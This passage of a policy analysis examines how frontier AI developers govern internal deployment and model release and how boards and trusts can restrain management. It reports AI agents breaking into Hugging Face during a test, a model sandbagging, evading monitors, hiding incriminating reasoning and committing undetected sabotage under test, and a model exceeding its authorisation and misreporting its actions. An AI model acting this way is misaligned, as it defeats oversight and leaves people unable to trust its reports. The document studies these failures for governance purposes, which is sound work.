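Internal deployment changes the risk a great deal. Employees start using the model in their everyday work, for example through a staff version of ChatGPT. According to 日本時事新聞, the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Containment can no longer be the main safeguard, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on monitoring.

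Before OpenAI gives staff access to a new model, it runs some tests for particular failures, such as getting round a security restriction. In other tests, it replays records of staff using its coding tool, Codex, to see how the new model tends to behave in similar situations. Once staff have access, OpenAI monitors all of the model's activity, looking especially for attempts to take data out of the company or send confidential information to somebody without permission.

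It is less clear who can refuse internal deployment than who can refuse a training run. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. Unless the company also names someone who must approve internal deployment, the gate is weaker than the one for training, even though deployment gives the model wider access to the company's systems.

Internal use can reveal problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a limited number of staff a model built to work on tasks for a long time. The model behaved badly in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and later restored access with more monitoring. A small trial among employees was a sensible way to find these problems, but it worked only because somebody was watching and could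 withdraw the model. Since November, OpenAI has also let outside organisations assess its alignment and monitoring from within the company, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's rules

Anthropic relies more on written risk assessments. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its periodic Risk Reports must cover certain models that only its staff use, as well as those it has released. If an internal model is much riskier than those already assessed, the company has 30 days to produce an analysis.

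This partly addresses Apollo's worry about abilities that outsiders don't know about, but it would be a slow way to stop harm. At OpenAI, the agents regained internet access on 8 July and had broken into Hugging Face by 11 July. An analysis due within 30 days could have helped the company decide whether to continue, but a gate would have required the analysis first.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The reviews are meant to show that the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. They cover Apollo's main scenario, in which a misaligned model takes over much of a company's research. They might not cover a case like OpenAI's, because the agents were taking a test and the model was not in large-scale use by staff. Rules about internal deployment can miss such cases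 unless they also apply to training and evaluation.

### Whether keeping a model internal makes it safer

In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

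Keeping a model inside the company has advantages. The company knows who its users are, can monitor everything the model does and can switch it off. Criminals can't buy access to it, and competitors can't train their own models on its answers. If the main danger is public misuse, restricting the model to employees removes most of that danger, though not the risk of theft or of misuse by an employee.

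If the main danger is misalignment, the case is much weaker. An internal model may have access to source code and infrastructure that no customer could reach, and may help train its successor. Researchers may also run it with fewer safeguards than the public version. In July, OpenAI's decision not to release its research model did not protect Hugging Face.

A company that kept its best models to itself would also have a stronger reason to use them heavily, because it would have given up the income from selling them. The gap between what the company could do and what outsiders knew it could do would grow, which is Apollo's second worry. Keeping a model internal is therefore reasonable as a temporary measure while a company works on a known problem, but as a permanent policy it would need checks on training and internal use at least as strict as the company's pre-release checks.

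## The release decision, from evidence to sign-off

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether its tests and safeguards are good enough to let strangers use the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most detail about how they do this. OpenAI assesses each model separately, while Anthropic assesses all its models together a few times a year and uses a shorter procedure for releases in between.

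### OpenAI's two reports

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an earlier report on safeguards already addresses the risk. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and large changes to an existing one, such as publishing its weights. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether the procedure applies.

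The evidence starts with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI chooses an "indicative threshold" beforehand, a score suggesting that a model may have reached a dangerous level. Testers try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could, so they use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools. The biological tests, for example, cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release. They check whether the model can help with problems in the laboratory or order materials online.

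Staff compile the scores into a *Capabilities Report*, with notes on anything that affects how to interpret them, and send it to the SAG. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold. It also considers how reliable the tests are, so a score above or below the threshold doesn't determine its finding. If it needs more evidence, it can recommend a "deep dive", such as having experts try to misuse the model or running a study in a real laboratory.

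A model that has crossed a threshold needs a *Safeguards Report*. The report lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, matches each with safeguards, and gives evidence of how well they work. It also estimates the residual risk and notes any limits to the evidence. If the danger is a malicious user, OpenAI can argue that the model resists jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round its refusals), that monitoring would catch the user in time, or that only trusted people will have access. If the danger is the model itself, OpenAI can argue that the model reliably follows instructions, that people and software would stop a harmful action, or that the model lacks the permissions to carry one out.

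The SAG weighs the two reports together with the threat model and comparable releases by other developers. It can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. At most, the group can recommend against releasing the model as planned. OpenAI wants the group's requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

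The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions within the group. Under the framework, the SAG has no power to "filibuster", so leadership can decide without it, and a release doesn't have to wait if the group is slow or divided. The board can reverse leadership's decision afterwards.

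Employees may request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. This is a useful check on leadership, which can't easily overrule the group without other employees being able to find out.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

OpenAI noted in 2025 that its two reports resembled ones Anthropic had introduced the year before. Anthropic has since changed its procedure. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, relies on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication.

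Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust normally have no vote on the decision, and have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk.

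For each threat, Anthropic's report must include an estimate of the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and an explanation of whether the benefits justify it. In principle, Anthropic could accept a considerable risk if it thought the benefits were large enough, whereas OpenAI's SAG assesses whether safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy also recommends what the whole industry should be able to show at each capability threshold, but the company doesn't promise to meet those recommendations unilaterally.

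Anthropic's procedure makes more room for internal criticism than OpenAI's. The people who sign the report must have their colleagues' objections in front of them, and the board sees those objections too. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. Each report must also cover what Anthropic has done since the last one, including cases where its safeguards differed from what it had described. OpenAI's framework requires the SAG to give reasons for its recommendation, but has no equivalent step in which colleagues challenge the evidence before the decision.

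### Anthropic's releases between reports

Anthropic releases models more often than it publishes Risk Reports. When it releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model. The analysis can be much narrower than a Risk Report and cover only how the model changes the earlier conclusions. Because the comparison is with models Anthropic has analysed, a series of small improvements should eventually trigger a new analysis, even if each is too small to trigger one alone.

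A separate clause makes the RSO responsible for approving "relevant" development and deployment decisions on the basis of the company's risk assessments. For a model released between Risk Reports, this approval is the actual release gate. The policy doesn't define which decisions are relevant, and the approval doesn't require the colleagues' review or the notice to the board that come with a full Risk Report. The company decides whether a model is significantly more capable. If it judges that a model falls just short of that, the release could go ahead on the RSO's approval and an analysis several months old.

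That may be reasonable for a small upgrade, since repeating the whole procedure for every release would take experts away from harder questions. But much then depends on one employee, who works alongside the people waiting to launch the model.

### Google DeepMind and the other developers

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is based on *critical capability levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The company also sets lower alert thresholds and draws up a response plan when a model reaches one. A model that has reached a critical level can go on general release only after a governance body finds the safety case adequate. The February 2025 version listed the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council among the bodies that might approve a response plan.

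On paper this committee has more power than OpenAI's SAG, because the release has to wait for its approval. However, Google has also said that its Launch Review forum approves model releases, and it isn't clear what would happen if the two bodies disagreed.

Four other developers have published shorter accounts. The table is based on their 2025 policies: Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework.

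| Company | Evidence | Who recommends | Who decides | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Early tests for warning signs, then a deeper assessment before and after safeguards | Staff who prepare a recommendation for deployment | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Risk remains above medium, or outweighs the model's benefits |
| Meta | Tests against specific catastrophic scenarios, and an assessment of residual risk | Reviewers from several disciplines | A group of senior leaders | The model would still significantly help someone carry out a scenario |
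| Amazon | Tests of the model's maximum ability, then tests of its safeguards | The evaluation team reports to a senior vice-president, the chief security officer and lawyers | Senior leadership, at a go/no-go review | The model reaches a threshold and safeguards can't adequately reduce the risk |
| xAI | Scores on benchmarks for dangerous knowledge and dishonesty | Not specified | Not specified | The model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted queries, or is dishonest in at least half of the cases in a test of honesty |

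Executives make the release decision at all three companies that name a decision-maker, and also at OpenAI and Anthropic. The policies differ mainly in how much information must reach those executives. Microsoft's officers receive a written case that the benefits outweigh the residual risk, and they must judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do.

xAI is the exception in stating numerical limits. An outsider with the same test could check whether a model had passed, which nobody can do with a phrase like "adequately reduce". The numbers themselves aren't reassuring, though. A model could be dishonest in 49% of cases and still meet the standard.

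Much less is known about the leading Chinese developers. None of the twelve policies in METR's December 2025 comparison came from a Chinese company, although Zhipu had promised at the Seoul summit to publish one. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed industry commitments to maintain safety teams and test their models. The commitments don't identify who inside each company can refuse a release. In July 2025, the research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published the nearest Chinese equivalent to a Western safety framework.

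China's government also requires companies to register public chatbots with the internet regulator, but that process has mostly concerned content. The lack of information about internal gates matters more because many of these companies publish their models' weights, so a mistake at the release stage can't be undone.

### Where judgement enters

At several points in these procedures, people with the same evidence could reasonably reach different decisions.

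Test results need interpretation. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can do it, but a model that fails might still succeed if someone used better prompts or tools. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model could do in real use. Developers have to guess how far the true ability lies above that bound, and the gap depends partly on how hard the testers tried. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted on its page of policy updates that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

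The problem gets worse if a model can *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on a test. OpenAI's framework calls for test methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, a cautious estimate of the most the model could do. Such an estimate is hard to make when the only evidence comes from a model that may be sandbagging.

The wording of thresholds leaves room for judgement. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. Two experts could agree on how much the model helped in an experiment and still disagree on whether the help was meaningful. The threshold is also hard to test directly, because nobody can ethically run a trial in which novices build a real weapon.

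Anthropic has tried to define its threshold for models that speed up AI research more exactly, and has found it hard. One test is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, so that one year brings as much as two did before. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year, doubled progress would mean an 81-fold improvement. The earlier wording left unclear whether a model would meet the threshold if AI tools kept progress at its old pace by making up for a slowdown elsewhere. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the trend might simply continue.

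In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research, but conceded that this judgment required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. This seems a good response to a borderline case, because the company did some of the work the threshold would have required without needing to be sure the model had reached it.

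OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, by which it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It does not say how low the probability must be. Any threshold would be hard to defend, because no such disaster has happened from which to estimate a rate.

Companies could be more exact about parts of the release decision, even though the overall decision would still be a judgement. OpenAI's framework already calls for staff to choose a measure of effectiveness and a minimum standard for each safeguard. If the company published those standards before testing a model, outsiders could see whether it had kept to them, and it would be harder to relax them for a particular launch.

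### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's procedure faced its hardest test so far in late summer 2026. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework was written mainly for models at the High level, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model became Critical. In the meantime, if a model did become Critical, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on version 2, pointed out that the response to Critical models was still missing.

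OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the company's approach (OpenAI, 2026). On 18 August, eleven days after finding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Most of the document dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Astra was the first model that needed the update, but OpenAI designated it as Critical on 1 September using the conditions in version 2, and released it two days later. On 28 September OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new practices.

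The evidence for the designation was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can be misleading if a model has seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

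One of the framework's two conditions for Critical is that a model can do this kind of thing in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI looked at the evidence as a whole and chose the higher rating, even though a browser and an operating system are arguably not "many". That rating brought stricter requirements and delay. There is more reason to trust a company's judgement when it goes against its commercial interest, as it did here.

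The decision that Astra's safeguards were sufficient is harder to assess. In a test of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but about one request in twelve still got through. An attacker would have roughly even odds of succeeding within eight tries if each attempt had the same independent chance of success, though real attempts aren't independent. OpenAI also had software to detect misuse, stricter refusals for suspicious accounts and a rule initially limiting Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Together, these layers may well have been enough, but *Path to Astra* concluded that they were while a new round of attacks on the safeguards was still under way.

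OpenAI also had to show that Astra would not attack anything on its own initiative. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test OpenAI's agents had been working on before the Hugging Face break-in, and gave each model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a separate simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

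Six days after release, OpenAI revised the card to explain how the ExploitGym test related to Astra's training. It also added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. This important qualification would have been more useful before the launch.

Astra's results were worse than Sol's in one respect, because it was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI released the model anyway, reasoning that these were artificial conditions and that Astra was less likely to break safety rules overall. But if a model can hide bad behaviour from the people testing it, good test results are weaker evidence that it behaves well. OpenAI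 acknowledged that it would need ways to check alignment that did not depend on reading the model's reasoning.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and releasing GPT-6.2

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI decided against releasing Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to go into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Kanchwala reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and the other of whether it reported its own actions honestly. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted by Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

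The two faults are particularly dangerous together. If an agent deletes files it was told to leave alone and reports this, its user can restore them, but if it hides the deletion, the user may not find out until much later.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is a practical way to decide whether to release it, because the developer doesn't have to say how much deception is acceptable. But if the old model behaved badly, a new one can pass while still behaving badly. A more capable model may also need to behave better than its predecessor just to keep the risk the same, since it can do more damage each time it misbehaves.

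OpenAI hasn't applied the comparison consistently either. It released GPT-6 Astra even though the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, probably because it regards alignment as its main protection and monitoring as a second layer, and so tolerates weaker monitoring more readily than weaker alignment. The framework contains no such rule, nor does it require a new model to be at least as well aligned as the old one. It would therefore have been hard to predict from the published procedure that GPT-6.1 would fail and GPT-6 would pass.

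OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1. Both are at the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for biology and chemistry, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported from the system card. Only Astra is also at the High level for self-improvement. Under version 2, a model reaches that level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

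This rating has little bearing on release. The only specific safeguard version 2 lists for it is security strong enough to protect the model from theft. That makes some sense, because a model that speeds up OpenAI's research does so whether or not customers can use it. A release gate therefore can't do much about this risk.

### What outsiders can and can't see

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 is good evidence that its release procedure can stop a model. The company had planned to launch the model within weeks, but cancelled because of test results that no outsider had seen and no law required it to act on. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for this but argues that a private company should not be the one deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

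It was also a relatively easy case. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so OpenAI could keep earning money from its best public model while it worked on a better successor. Refusing to release GPT-6 Astra itself would have cost far more. OpenAI did use the gate to delay that model, add safeguards and restrict some of its abilities, but it still released the model. There is no public example yet of OpenAI giving up a model that was a major advance on anything it sold.

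It isn't known who stopped GPT-6.1. The SAG may have recommended against release and leadership agreed, Jain's team may have withdrawn the model before it reached the SAG, or leadership may have decided first. The difference matters for the next hard case, because only a SAG recommendation that leadership followed would show that the advisory group's opinion carries weight. *Path to Astra* likewise gives OpenAI's conclusion about GPT-6 Astra but not the SAG's recommendation.

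The public also learns least about the models that fail. OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasons for major deployments, so a model it never deploys doesn't need a system card. Outsiders know that GPT-6.1 did worse on two tests, but not by how much, or whether staff kept using it. Anthropic's policy similarly has it explain in its Risk Reports why it thinks it can go ahead with the models it has, but it doesn't have to report a release that the RSO turned down.

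Without these records, outsiders cannot tell how often a gate blocks a release or how often executives overrule their advisers. A company could fix much of this with little effort by publishing, for each release decision, what the advisory group recommended and whether leadership followed it.

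## Boards and trusts above management

The chief executive has the final say at the release gate at OpenAI, and shares it with one employee at Anthropic. A board or trust above these people matters most when they are wrong or when the company badly needs the money from a release. The committees below them can't do much in those cases, because executives appoint the committees' members or can overrule their decisions.

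To be useful, a body above management has to hear about a problem before the release, preferably from someone other than the executives whose plan it is judging. Its members need time to read the evidence, enough expertise to notice what is missing, and the freedom to refuse without losing their jobs or a large amount of money. They also need a power they would be willing to use. Directors who can only dismiss the chief executive may let a doubtful release go ahead because dismissal seems out of proportion to one disagreement. They would find it much easier to use a power to delay a single model, though that power is formally weaker.

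### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's original board had about as much formal power as a board can have. Its directors ran a nonprofit that controlled the company's commercial arm, so investors could not vote them out. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested heavily in the company. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. He was reinstated four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

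OpenAI's directors backed down because they would otherwise have been in charge of a company with almost no staff. No court or shareholder vote forced them to. The employees' threat to leave was credible because Microsoft was ready to hire them, and many of them had a financial stake in OpenAI's success.

The crisis is a less clear guide to safety decisions. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later blamed a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, while Fortune cites reports that safety was part of the cause. Either way, the directors asked staff to accept the loss of a popular leader for a reason they barely explained. A board that delayed a model over a bad test result would be asking for much less, and could show people the result.

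Some employees might now take the board's side. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition about the speed of AI development. The crisis is therefore strong evidence that a board can't win against nearly all of its staff, but weak evidence that a board can't stop a release.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, with Altman among its first members. The committee began with a 90-day review of the company's safety and security. That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent committee of the board. Its chair was Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site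 Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

Under OpenAI's 2024 arrangements, management briefed the committee on safety tests for major releases and reported to it on monitoring after release. The committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until its concerns were addressed. It had already reviewed the launch criteria and test results for o1, then the company's new model.

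The SSC's position changed in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove all of its directors. The SSC is part of the foundation. In a memorandum with California's attorney general, OpenAI agreed that the committee could require changes to safety procedures. Stokel-Walker reports that the committee can also halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

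The committee's power is significant because it can decide that a rule is too weak for a particular model, even if management followed the rule. OpenAI would also find it harder to abandon an agreement with a state than to drop a sentence from a voluntary policy.

The SSC is only partly independent of the commercial company. Kolter serves only on the foundation's board, so he owes the commercial company no duty as a director. Many of the foundation's other directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for them "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thinks the settlement is better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants.

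Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the committee in September 2026, adding to its expertise. He also attends meetings of the commercial board without a vote, which should help the committee hear about plans early. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked the world to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. A member who says this publicly at the start is unlikely to approve everything he is shown, though he is only one member of the committee.

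The committee's weakest point is probably its access to information. OpenAI promised in 2024 that the SSC would regularly meet representatives of the safety and security teams, but the committee still depends on management for most of what it knows. Korbak and colleagues addressed the open letter about their dismissal to the SSC and two other bodies, as the people responsible for overseeing safety. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that OpenAI defended the dismissals by citing an alleged breach of trust. Whoever was right, if the SSC first learned of the dispute from the public letter, it learned of it late.

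The committee's power over OpenAI's written rules is also less clear than its power over releases. In 2024 the company planned a single safety framework that the SSC would approve. Under the 2026 Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's legal department manages changes to the framework and presents the important ones to the SSC "for oversight". The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary has the same role, because it is responsible for compliance with the EU Code. As in the Preparedness Framework, "oversight" does not necessarily include a right to refuse.

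There is no public case of the SSC halting a release against management's wishes. Its power may still affect releases, since executives may hold back a model they expect the committee to refuse. But outsiders can't tell whether the power deters executives in this way or whether the committee would never dare to use it.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose main job is to choose directors. The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it can elect and remove four of the seven directors. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The founders helped choose the first five trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, thinks this could either help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise doubts about the trustees'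 independence. Stokel-Walker quotes him calling the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

In October 2026 the trust had four members and an empty seat, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other members were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Shah is the only one of the original five members who remains. Christiano, now on OpenAI's committee, was also one of the five.

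The trustees are capable people with little reason to do the founders a favour, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This has mattered more since April 2026, when Anthropic gave the trustees a part in assessing risk in addition to their job of picking directors. The trust now has a right to regular briefings, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers.

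Approving the reviewers is a practical way for trustees to make up for missing expertise, because they can make sure that someone competent and independent looks for flaws in a technical argument. It also stops management from picking lenient reviewers. The trust still has much more influence over the evidence than over the decision, except when a Risk Report relies heavily on marginal risk. That exception is well chosen, because a company under pressure will find it very tempting to argue that its competitors already sell something just as dangerous.

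Accounts of the trust's other powers differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions and that its governing terms are secret. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic, in its share-offering filing, denies that the trustees have authority over daily management or strategy. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, offers an explanation that fits both accounts. Before the listing, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the trust could then try to prevent them through the directors it had elected.

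This works only if the trust keeps its seats filled. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had still not replaced him in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For about five months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted management without help from another director. The trust had also been slow in its early years, when it appointed only one director although it could have appointed three out of five.

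### Anthropic's shares and the limits of the trust

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public, and the shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of company shares, which separate the right to a share of profits from the right to make decisions.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
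| A | Public investors and others, including the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose | No |
| T | The trust, which holds the only share | Election and removal of a majority of directors | No |
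| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Public investors can't vote out a board that gives up profit for safety. As long as the founders vote together, investors can't elect any directors. If most of the founders don't agree, their share of the vote is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a disagreement between them would give public investors real influence. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their company for 90 days. The directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. Investors could replace only about a third of the seats they vote on in any one year.

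The trust's share has no expiry date, but others can change the trust's powers. Anthropic has described a "failsafe" that lets a large enough majority of stockholders amend the arrangement. Before the listing, the company's certificate allowed the trust's share to convert to an ordinary share only if the trust consented and large majorities in several classes approved. Anthropic had not published the trust's governing agreement, which loops concluded must contain any way of dismantling the trust without its consent. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust under the new structure if employees join them.

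This structure protects the trust fairly well from investors, but much less well from the company's founders and staff. If the trustees wanted to stop a model that both groups wanted to release, they would be in roughly the position of OpenAI's board in 2023, except that their opponents would also have votes. If founders and staff disagreed, however, the trust would be hard to remove. Employees might well support it in a dispute over safety, and the structure gives their support some legal force.

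The law may also limit how far the trust's directors could go. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, has pointed out that they owe duties to stockholders like other directors, and has suggested that they probably couldn't act as drastically as OpenAI's board did. But Anthropic's directors must also consider the people its conduct affects and its public purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A director who delayed a dangerous model after weighing the cost to investors would have a good defence. The duty doesn't require a director to delay it, though, and reasonable directors could weigh these interests very differently.

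Below the trust, Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has relevant experience in proving to regulators that drugs are safe, but running Novartis can't leave him much time. Because the trust controls the board, stock exchange rules allow Anthropic to do without an independent nominating committee. The company has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. She is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, and she helps choose the directors who oversee her.

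Frazier found nothing in the filing that explicitly requires the company to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model. The trust can choose the directors, but that doesn't guarantee that a release decision will reach them in time.

### Google DeepMind's councils and a joint board

Google DeepMind has nothing comparable above its management. Executives lead its two main safety bodies. Shane Legg, a co-founder, has led the AGI Safety Council, and the chief operating officer has co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Members of these bodies understand the models, see internal evidence early and can change a project without a public fight. But they can't check management as a group, because they are part of it. Alphabet's board can overrule them, but Google DeepMind is only one part of the huge company it oversees, and Google's two founders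 control most of the shareholder votes.

In 2021, OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review releases of their most capable models. A partner's engineers can understand the evidence better than most outside directors, and they can object to the other company's plans without risking their jobs. But both companies stand to gain from a successful product, so a joint board is more likely to catch one partner's carelessness than to resist a release that both want. The two companies also have to agree on what counts as deployment, because a trial with real users can do harm before either company calls it a launch.

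### Whether these bodies can restrain a company

Supporters make a good argument that this kind of oversight can protect a cautious executive, whether or not trustees could defeat a determined chief executive. If shareholders could remove the board after a bad quarter, an executive who held back a model would risk being replaced by somebody who would release it. Anthropic's structure makes that much harder, and OpenAI's foundation can protect its executives in the same way. Regular briefings also help, because managers have to explain their decisions to people who weren't involved, and may notice a weak argument when they write it down.

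Protection from investors can make a board hard to control. Fortune gives the example of Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker whose independent board took political positions that its owner, Unilever, couldn't easily stop. In response, several American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion in total. A critic of the arrangement told Fortune that the directors "could do whatever they wanted" and were hard to remove. At an AI developer, the arrangement is meant to provide some of that freedom, but the same rules would also protect trustees who failed to do their job. At Anthropic, only the other trustees can ordinarily replace a trustee.

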